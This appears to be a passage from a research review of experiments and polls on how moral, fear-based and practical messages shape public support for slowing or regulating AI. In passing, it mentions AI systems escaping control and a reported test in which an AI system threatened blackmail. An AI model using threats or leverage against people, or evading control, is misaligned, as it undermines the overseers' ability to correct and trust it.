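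They also played a game for real money. The researchers told participants that each would negotiate with someone who held the opposite view of the algorithm. Each participant chose one of six policies, ranging from using the algorithm fully to not using it at all. Each policy gave the partner a different share of the payoff, from nothing to everything in steps of a fifth. For example, an opponent of the algorithm who chose not to use it at all offered the partner nothing. The players reached a deal only if both chose the same policy, so refusing to compromise was risky. The researchers measured compromise by the share that participants offered.

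The next table compares people who read the moral message with each of the other two groups. Kodapanakkal and colleagues published seven of these ten figures, and the three with asterisks are differences between their figures. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.15.

| Outcome | Moral message against control (d) | Moral against practical message (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the uncompromising candidate | +0.22 | +0.16 |
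| Support for the compromising candidate | −0.18* | −0.11 |
| Willingness to work with the uncompromising manager | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Willingness to work with the compromising manager | −0.21* | −0.25 |
| Share offered to the partner in the game | −0.16 | −0.10* |

Every figure suggests less compromise after the moral message. The differences from the control group are small but fairly consistent. The evidence of a difference from the practical message is weaker, and in the game, the only measure of behaviour with money at stake, that difference is within the margin of error. Moral arguments therefore probably make people slightly more stubborn, but the evidence that they do so more than practical arguments is mixed.

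These averages include participants who still supported the algorithm after reading the arguments against it. The moral message could have made some of them more stubborn too, but the main results don't separate them from the algorithm's opponents. The difference matters for a campaign to slow AI because stubborn allies and stubborn opponents have opposite effects on a negotiation.

### Anger and disgust

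Kodapanakkal and colleagues looked for emotions that might explain the moralization. In studies 2 and 3, people who read the moral message reported more anger at the technology than the control group did (d = 0.32 and 0.37) and more disgust (0.23 and 0.42). The practical message increased neither. People who felt more disgust also had more moral conviction in both studies, but people who felt more anger did so only in study 2. Fear had no such link with moral conviction.

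In study 3, people who read the practical message gave more thought to the algorithm's financial cost (d = 0.55), and people who thought more about cost tended to have less moral conviction. Talking about money may lead people to judge the algorithm by its value for money rather than by whether it is right or wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the emotions, so these links are only suggestive. Anger may have produced moral conviction, or people may have become angry because they saw the algorithm as wrong. The moral message made people angrier than the practical one did, but not more opposed. A campaigner who judges a speech against AI companies by how angry the audience gets could therefore overrate it.

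### How close these messages come to hubris and greed

The moral messages were about harm, liberty and fairness, not the arrogance or greed of the technology's developers. An accusation of hubris might be more persuasive than a complaint about a biased product because it gives people someone to blame, or less persuasive because it sounds like a personal attack.

The practical message is also fairly different from the technical-accident frame, because it was about the technology being a poor use of money, not about people getting hurt. In these experiments, "harm" and "damage" were on the moral side. A speaker who describes a possible AI disaster in purely technical language and blames nobody may therefore still lead the audience to see AI as a moral issue.

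The words people use in their own objections to AI fit that possibility. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) analysed the reasons people gave for finding particular uses of AI acceptable or unacceptable. The value that appeared most often was care, meaning a dislike of other people's suffering. Fairness appeared more often than care for two uses, an AI lawyer and an AI that interviews people about their eligibility for government services.

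Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured support for using a product, not for slowing AI. Someone who objects to biased hiring software might want better software, and so more development. Cost is a good reason for an employer not to buy an algorithm, but it is an awkward argument for a slowdown because slowing AI has costs too. Opponents of a slowdown can also make practical arguments, as President Trump does when he warns about China. Moral and practical messages tied in this study, but they may not tie for a policy when the best practical arguments are against it.

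The researchers also submitted the paper in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when fewer Americans had direct experience of AI or a settled opinion about it.

### Moral opposition to AI in headlines and surveys

Since then, AI itself has become a moral issue for some people. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied this in news headlines, surveys and a task where people could choose whether to use AI. Their 2025 preprint, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which they have since revised, did not test persuasive messages.

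The headlines came from a large collection of American English and dated from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. According to the researchers' own summary, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they analysed 69,890 headlines, AI ranked above both other technologies, and moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Moral language can defend a technology as well as condemn it, so these figures measure how moral the debate has become, not how hostile it is. They also don't show whether the headlines mention hubris or greed.

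Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and companionship. Only a minority (6% to 44%) opposed AI outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of a moral objection. They said that their opposition did not depend on the risks and benefits (consequence insensitivity), that a small amount of AI use was as wrong as a large amount (quantity insensitivity), and that it would be wrong even in a society that accepted it (universalism). In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents showed consequence insensitivity for three of the four uses of AI.

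People who objected on moral grounds to one use of AI, such as AI art, were also more likely to object to others, such as AI companions. A statistical model with a single underlying attitude to AI fitted the answers best. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that opponents have a general moral feeling about AI rather than judging each use by its own risks and benefits.

That conclusion may go too far. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI and found that people distinguish sharply between them. Differences between the applications accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings. Five qualities predicted very accurately which applications people would accept: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. The two findings are compatible,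 because some people can be more hostile than others to AI in general while nearly everyone dislikes some uses more than others. But the second shows that an application's perceived risks and benefits still matter, as does its perceived unnaturalness, which is close to the playing-God objection.

In the last part of the research, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants from two of their surveys back after 75 and 573 days and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization in the earlier survey.

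This suggests that moral attitudes to AI can last, and that people act on them even at some disadvantage to themselves. It doesn't show that a moral message would have the same effect, because these participants already had their convictions when the researchers first surveyed them. Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured conviction just after people had read a message and did not check whether it lasted. Declining to use AI is also a personal choice, and someone who refuses to use it may have no interest in policy.

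### What opponents mean by "no matter how great the benefits"

The claim that most opponents of AI disregard consequences depends on how they understood the question. The approach comes from research on GM food, some of it by Yoel Inbar, who is also an author of the AI preprint. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked Americans whether genetic engineering of plants and animals "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 64% who opposed genetic engineering, 71% agreed. Scott and colleagues called those who agreed absolutists and concluded that many opponents would not respond to arguments about risks and benefits.

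In *No Absolutism Here*, the psychologists Gray and Schein (2016) re-examined the same data and disagreed. They found that the absolutists who saw the most risk in GM food also wanted the most regulation, and that this link was stronger among absolutists than among other opponents. If absolutists disregarded harm, the link should have been weaker. They also asked readers to consider whether child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, yet harm to children is the whole reason for the prohibition. People who agree with such a statement may be unable to imagine the benefits.

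Later experiments support that reading. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five studies of the question used to identify absolutists. Most apparent absolutists misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified it and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell to almost nothing. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

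Opponents of AI may have understood their questions better than opponents of genetically modified food did, since most Americans have used AI and can picture its benefits more easily. Still, the share of AI opponents who would reject it whatever the evidence is probably lower than the surveys suggest, though no one has yet run the same checks on AI. This objection applies less to the link between moralization and later use of AI, because that link is based on behaviour.

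### Whether moralizing AI is a cost

Some researchers who study moral opposition to AI regard it as a problem. The summary reposted by Marginal Revolution describes an opponent who gives one reason after another, each of which fails under mild scrutiny, and concludes that "you're probably not watching someone think. You're watching someone feel." In June 2026, Oldemburgo de Mello published an essay called *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. The worry is that people who see AI as simply wrong will stop taking part in decisions about how to develop and regulate it. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found a small drop in willingness to compromise, which gives this worry some experimental support.

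But a firm moral objection can be reasonable. Hicks (2016) pointed out in *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* that people can reject a calculation of the total risks and benefits of GM food without ignoring evidence. They may think that consumers have a right to know what they are eating, that a few corporations take the benefits while everyone else bears the risks, or that industry controls decisions that should be democratic. Evidence that the benefits are widely shared might answer such people, but evidence that the total benefits are large does not.

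The same objections apply to AI, and the second is close to the greed frame. Someone who thinks a handful of companies are imposing a risk on everybody without asking could say that no benefit would justify it, but still change their mind if the public gained a real say. Oldemburgo de Mello partly accepts the general point in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), a follow-up to the June essay. She agrees that a moral objection that doesn't depend on consequences could be reasonable, then asks whether such an objection to AI is.

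Moral conviction may also be politically useful. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany. Compared with other opponents, those who said that risks and benefits made no difference to them considered the issue more personally important, supported restrictions more strongly, and were more willing to engage in activism. These are correlations, and the activism finding is based on what people said they would do. The results fit earlier research, cited by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, that links moral conviction to political engagement and collective action.

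The best argument for moral messages about AI may be that they could make existing supporters care more. Most Americans already say that AI is moving too fast, but it is a low priority for voters, so a campaign has more to gain from strengthening existing supporters' concern than from persuading new ones. In study 3, the moral message made people's position on hiring algorithms more important and more central to them, while the practical message had no significant effect on either. If the same happened with slowing AI, the two messages could produce identical poll results but very different numbers of letters to legislators. Nobody has tested this, and rating an issue as more important just after reading about it takes much less effort than writing to a legislator.

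Reduced willingness to compromise matters more for some policies than for others. Supporters who will accept nothing short of a ban could sink a bill that slows AI moderately, which is closer to what most Americans say they want. Supporters who compromise too easily could let companies weaken the bill until it doesn't slow AI at all. Kodapanakkal and colleagues similarly say that the side effects of moral messages may benefit someone who is sure of being right but harm someone who wants to bring two sides together.

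Arguments can also change opinions that people hold with moral conviction. In a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that the most successful of several counterarguments, apparently a moral one, changed the minds of 31% of absolutist opponents of GM food. Companies that want to avoid an AI slowdown could try moral arguments too, for example that it is wrong to delay a technology that might cure diseases.

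## Experiments with messages about AI risk

A message that accuses AI developers of hubris also tells people that AI is dangerous, and that warning alone may change their minds. To isolate the effect of the accusation, researchers need to know how much opinion changes when people hear about the danger without anyone being blamed. Several experiments since 2020 have measured this. Unlike the geoengineering studies, they are about AI, and most concern AI in general rather than a single product such as hiring software. None of them tested a moral-transgression message, so they provide only a baseline for comparison.

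### A one-sentence warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that came closest to testing an overreach message about AI. The researchers ran it in March 2020 within a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group also read that some people think AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A third group read that some say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A fourth group read both.

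Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). The last column below shows each group's difference from the control group divided by the standard deviation (about 0.9).

| Text | Average support for AI | Difference from control (d) |
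|---|---|---|
| Definition only (control) | 2.50 | |
| Social progress | 2.59 | +0.10 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 | −0.10 |
| Both | 2.55 | +0.06 |

The only statistically significant difference was between the social progress and Pandora's box groups. Bingaman and colleagues report a d of 0.17, though their averages imply about 0.20. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't tell whether the Pandora's box message lowered support, the social progress message raised it, or both. With 490 people in the Pandora's box group and 469 in the control group, the true effect of the Pandora's box message could be anywhere from nothing to a d of about −0.23.

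The test was also further from the hubris frame than the name "Pandora's box" suggests. Participants read one sentence about danger that mentioned no scientist, company or forbidden act. They never saw the frame's name or the other names communication researchers sometimes give it, "Frankenstein's monster" and "runaway science", which suggest scientists who go too far.

Bingaman and colleagues randomly showed participants no picture, products such as Amazon's voice assistant, two friendly-looking robots, or menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The film pictures may have conveyed some of what the sentence left out, since such films are often about inventors who lose control of what they made. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice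 assistants with the social progress text.

That gap of about half a point overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if all 16 groups held the same views, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. But some of the gap is probably real, because text and picture matched best in those two groups and the overall interaction between texts and pictures was significant.

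### A full article

One sentence is a weak treatment, and longer texts have had larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, American adults read either a mock news article of a little over 400 words or, in the control group, only a definition of AI. One version of the article described the benefits of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects negatively, suggesting, for example, that students might never learn to write and might spend more time with devices than with teachers.

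The table shows how far each article moved average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
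| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications | No significant change | +0.31 |

The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error. If the figures are right, the p-values imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. On that estimate, the risks article lowered support for developing AI by about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the effects of both moral and practical arguments against hiring algorithms, and raised support for regulation by only about 0.1.

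The ceiling problem could explain part of that difference, since regulation is already popular. People may also turn against a technology without concluding that the federal government should manage it. A campaigner who measured only attitudes to AI would overestimate how much the article increased support for regulation.

The last row comes closest to measuring support for slowing AI, and the researchers interpret agreement with its statement as a preference for slower development. But the statement is about releasing applications, and a company could hold back its products while continuing to develop more powerful systems at full speed.

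Uneven exclusions may also have biased the results, as in Waytz and Young's writing task. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but this rule couldn't affect the control group, which had no article. That left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the benefits group and 877 in the risks group. If the groups started out equal in size, the rule removed about a third of the people assigned to read an article.

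Comparing the two articles with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both. Their readers differed by 0.91 points in support for development (d of about 0.5). The articles clearly changed opinion, but whether the warning caused most of the change is less certain than the table suggests.

As a side effect, the risks article made readers less inclined to believe that science can overcome almost any problem and more inclined to believe that it replaces old problems with new ones, a shift of 0.22 points. So even a warning without accusations may slightly reduce goodwill toward science. Accusing researchers of arrogance might reduce it more, but the experiment didn't test this.

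### Headlines about extinction

That article covered mostly everyday risks. Some researchers worry that warnings about human extinction backfire, either because people don't believe them or because they distract from harms AI already causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), for instance, argues that talking to people directly about the most severe risks will not build the movement needed to demand action. Rankings of campaign messages are also relevant to this claim.

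Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether messages about AI's catastrophic risks distract people from its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with opening paragraphs about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

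In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result was borderline after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third.

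This answers one objection to extinction warnings, at least for individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether such warnings distract the institutions that decide on funding and regulation. It also leaves unclear how beliefs about AI risk relate to support for policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on how capable people thought AI was of causing each kind of harm, and how likely and serious they thought that harm was.

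### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

Johanna Roniger asked about policy directly in a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned about 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because they escape control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

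The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The pattern was different for regulation. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, the hope article most of all, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The fear article therefore showed no clear advantage in increasing support for regulation.

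Roniger's explanation is that people support regulation when they think it would work. Readers of the hope article had more confidence in regulation and also found the article more credible. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more, so a frightening message that explains how regulation would help might do better than either article. An accusation of hubris or greed gives listeners no reason to expect regulation to work, so a speaker who wants regulation may need to add one.

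Roniger did not randomly assign the emotions, so their links with support are only suggestive. She used only one article per appeal, and the articles differed in content as well as tone. She describes the work as her first study of this kind and says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a d of about 0.23 or more, and the difference between two warnings is probably smaller than that.

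### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether a change of vocabulary is enough to alter opinion. Critics complain that describing AI as if it were human, for example by saying that a model "thinks", exaggerates what it is. Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues gave American participants seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems. Some read versions with human-like language, and others read versions that gave the same facts without it.

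The language made little difference. When the researchers compared how well the data fitted an effect and no effect, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes. Moral language differs from human-like language, and the earlier experiment on the words "create" and "construct" suggests that a single word can sometimes matter. But the result is a reason not to assume that new wording will change people's views when the facts stay the same.

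Hou and colleagues also wanted to check that one reading session could change opinions at all, so they assigned a fifth group, with 97 people in the final analysis, to a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a report of tests in which an AI system threatened blackmail. The packet had some moral content, since the Hinton story describes how he consoles himself about his part in developing AI by saying that somebody else would have done it.

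Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading. Afterward, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more likely to think humans might lose control of AI, and the average even fell slightly.

That fall is misleading because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked about different statements after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. One was that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Average agreement fell in every group, but least among people who read the Doomsday packet. The table uses the other four groups, which read neutral explanations, as a control. The differences in the last column come from the published averages, on five-point scales.

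| Outcome | Change after Doomsday packet | Average change after the other packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

By this measure, the packet probably increased worry about losing control, and its other effects were larger than the before-and-after figures indicate. Part of the difference may come from the neutral packets, since people who read about recommendation systems had less reason to think about losing control.

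The packet did not lead people to hold developers more responsible when Hou and colleagues asked about everyday mishaps, such as a chatbot's false answer. Frightening people about AI doesn't necessarily make them blame its developers. The researchers did not ask about slowing or regulating AI.

### What the Harvard survey cannot establish

Hou and colleagues used neutral packets as a comparison. Many studies of AI warnings have no such comparison and instead ask the same people the same questions before and after a message, then attribute any change to the message.

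*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey from a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a short talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superintelligence. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

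That headline number exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. This counts as a 20-point rise even if only a few people near the middle changed their answers. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

The audience also differed from the public before the event began. On arrival, 93% of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In surveys using the same statement, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument.

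Of the about 180 people who came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match only 89 across both surveys. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of those 40 left because the talk annoyed them, the results omit the people it persuaded least.

The study had no control group. Outside news is unlikely to have changed so many minds in about an hour, so something at the event probably did. But people who answer the same question again just after an author has made his case in front of them may give the answer that seems expected. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The results also can't separate the effect of the talk from that of the discussion, or show whether anyone still held the same view a month later. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether AI development should slow down.

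Differences within the audience are more informative. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result. AI experts who were given readings on AI safety showed only a slight, inconclusive increase in concern.

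Other before-and-after studies have some of the same weaknesses. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, who became more concerned about AI after reading any of several stories about its harms. Everyone read a story, so some of the overall rise could be due to people being asked twice. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* used a similar design to study opinion on an AI moratorium in April 2023, with only 50 people for each news item or other piece of media.

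### Wording the pause question in 2023

In 2023, pollsters also tested how much a warning within a poll question affected support for a pause. That March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing the largest AI systems. In early April, YouGov told 20,810 American adults about the letter and its fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% said yes.

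Critics suggested that the question had influenced the answer, so YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens and randomly gave each one of three versions of the question. In the same month, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked a more neutral version for the think tank Rethink Priorities, in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added that others disagreed.

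| Poll | What the question included | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | The letter and its warning | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The letter, its warning and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss | "Some" leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% |

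Elsey and Moss report that support in YouGov's second poll ranged from 58% to 61%, while YouGov's own account puts the low end at 57%.

Only the three versions in the second poll can be compared fairly, because YouGov assigned them at random. Support was four points higher when the question mentioned the letter and its warning than when it was asked plainly. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error on that difference is more than seven points, so the warning may have had no effect or a fairly large one. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but a more cautious reading is that the poll was too small to tell.

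In the second poll, even people who got the plain version had answered questions about nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI, before the question about a pause. This could have raised support in all three groups and made the differences between them smaller.

The 51% is not clearly the effect of neutral wording, because Elsey and Moss did not randomly assign people to their version or to YouGov's. Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,444 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and weighted the answers to match the population. YouGov used its own panel. YouGov's two polls gave results eight points apart with the same wording, a bigger difference than any among the three versions. Who took part, what they had just been asked and how recently the letter had been in the news can matter as much as the wording.

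All these figures measure how the public responded to a new proposal in the first months after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They are a poor guide to how many Americans want a pause now.

### Restrictions for everyone, AI for oneself

A warning can also increase people's support for a restriction without changing their own behavior. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, found this among parents of teenagers. In their first experiment, 993 American parents read that AI improves writing and language performance while students use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had learned with an AI system later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it.

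The parents then said how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription for their own child. Their answers had real consequences, because some could receive the subscription. The warning had virtually no effect on what they would pay, but 57% of parents who read it said they would prefer that no student could use AI tools, compared with 44% of those who did not read it.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain this as a rat race. Parents offered over 60% more for the subscription when they imagined that 80% of other teenagers used AI than when they imagined that 20% did. A parent may fear that AI harms children's learning and still buy the subscription so that their own child doesn't fall behind. A rule that applies to everyone removes that reason to buy it.

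A researcher who looked only at whether people used AI less would conclude that the warning had failed, even though support for restricting AI rose by 13 points. The warning raised support by stating a plain fact about lost skills, without mentioning arrogant or greedy companies. But banning AI for students is very different from slowing its development, and parents may feel more strongly about their children's schooling than about the pace of research.

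### Counterarguments and lasting effects

In public debate, people rarely hear a warning without a reply. Experiments that presented both sides had mixed results. In Bingaman and colleagues' study, the group that read both the warning and the social progress sentence ended up slightly above the control group, which suggests that an optimistic sentence can cancel out an alarming one. But this group did not differ significantly from the group that read only the warning. In YouGov's second poll, adding the critics' reply lowered support for a pause by one point, well within the margin of error.

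Two other studies suggest that a warning can still affect opinion when people also see some opposing material. All the parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' study read about AI's benefits, and the warning still changed how many wanted a ban. Roniger's question about a pause included different opinions on the proposal, and her fear article still increased support. In both cases, the opposing material was short and did not dispute the warning. A direct rebuttal from a scientist or an AI company might do more to weaken the warning's effect.

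The replies also left out one of the main arguments against slowing AI, President Trump's objection that a slowdown might help China. YouGov's critics spoke of economic and social benefits, and Bingaman and colleagues' optimistic sentence was a promise of better lives. On the China argument, AI may be dangerous but slowing down would be more dangerous, so we can learn little about its effect from tests of a general promise of benefits.

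Less is known about how long the effects last. Bingaman and colleagues measured only immediate reactions and called for research on durability. In the experiments with longer articles, headlines and the Doomsday packet, participants also answered the questions in the same sitting. The best available comparison is the geoengineering experiment with the "hack the planet" message, in which the plain warning's effect had disappeared after five days.

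The effects of warnings about AI might fade more slowly, because encountering AI in the news and at work may remind people of what they read, or faster, because people who use AI every day without trouble have reason to doubt the warnings. Hou and colleagues suggest that small effects could build up over repeated exposure. To test these possibilities, researchers would have to give people several messages over weeks, include some replies to those messages, and follow up with participants well after the last message.

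## Message tests run by campaigns and pollsters

Academic researchers have mostly kept blame out of their warnings about AI. Campaign groups and pollsters have tested some messages that accuse AI companies of robbery or of putting profit before people. These tests come closer to the greed frame than most academic experiments do, but they are harder to learn from. An organisation choosing a slogan can find out which option people like best without using a control group. Many of these organisations also have a stake in the results because they want AI regulated.

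### How a MaxDiff test works

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* advises campaigners not to lead with extinction. It is based partly on a MaxDiff test that Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors ran for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand action on AI, and they hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

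An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the United States tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

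With 15 questions of four messages each, participants saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times, usually alongside different ones. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. Picking from four messages is easier than ranking all 18, and participants can't call every message "very compelling", as they could on a rating scale.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message appeared 3,500 times, and people chose it as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times. Its score is

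(1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2

Every question produces exactly one "most" and one "least", so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero, however good or bad the messages are. A negative score means that a message did worse than the other messages, not that it put people off.

In both invented examples below, 50% of a control group supports slowing AI, and people prefer the messages that change their opinions most.

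| Message | Support after reading, case A | Support after reading, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 62% | 53% |
| Children | 61% | 51% |
| Inequality | 59% | 50% |
| Extinction | 58% | 46% |

A MaxDiff test would rank the messages in the same order in both cases, even though the extinction message raises support by eight points in case A and lowers it by four in case B. Researchers would need a control group to tell whether a message works slightly less well than its rivals or lowers support.

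The size of the gaps between scores can also mislead. If everybody finds the jobs message very slightly more compelling than the extinction message, they will pick it every time they compare the two, and the scores will be far apart even though the messages have almost the same effect.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds or make them act. Extinction warnings do badly when people choose between short messages, but Roniger's frightening article about AI catastrophe had the strongest effect on support for a pause. The texts and samples were different, so these results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that the messages people prefer are the most persuasive.

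### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Messages about jobs scored highest in the MaxDiff test, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and those about extinction came last.

Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Results for other themes varied more between groups. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, women favoured messages about children more than men did, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

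Inequality is the theme closest to the greed frame, so its weak result is a reason to doubt that resentment of the rich is enough to build support for a campaign. But a message can say that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor without accusing anybody of greed, and a message about jobs can accuse employers of it. Trippenbach and colleagues grouped their messages by theme and by persuasive tactic, such as telling a story or appealing to consensus, but did not compare messages that blamed someone with messages that didn't.

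Some people brought up greed themselves. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, a participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" in AI "just see dollar signs". The greed frame may feel true to many people without being the most compelling reason to sign a petition.

With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also give a whole theme a low score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker described AI as a good therapist that later made them doubt what was real. The other two messages averaged about zero. Inequality might have ranked higher with three different messages.

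In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore worry people without making them want a policy, unless it also explains what the government could do.

### What a dial measures

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show their reaction as they listen to a speech or script. Researchers plot the average reading at each moment. The plot can show which sentence people liked, unlike a single rating of the whole message at the end.

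*What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, includes a test of five messages about AI policy. YouGov collected the data from 2,911 adults in December 2025. Participants listened to recordings of the messages and rated how persuasive each was, from 0 to 100, as it played. Afterwards, they gave each message a considered rating. The test had no control group that heard no message, so the ratings don't show whether any of the five changed support for a policy.

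The copyright message, which came closest to a pure accusation, was that technology companies led by American billionaires were using people's creative work without consent or payment. It included the line "that's not progress; it's robbery". As listeners heard those words, the average reading rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds, the steepest climb in any of the messages, according to the report.

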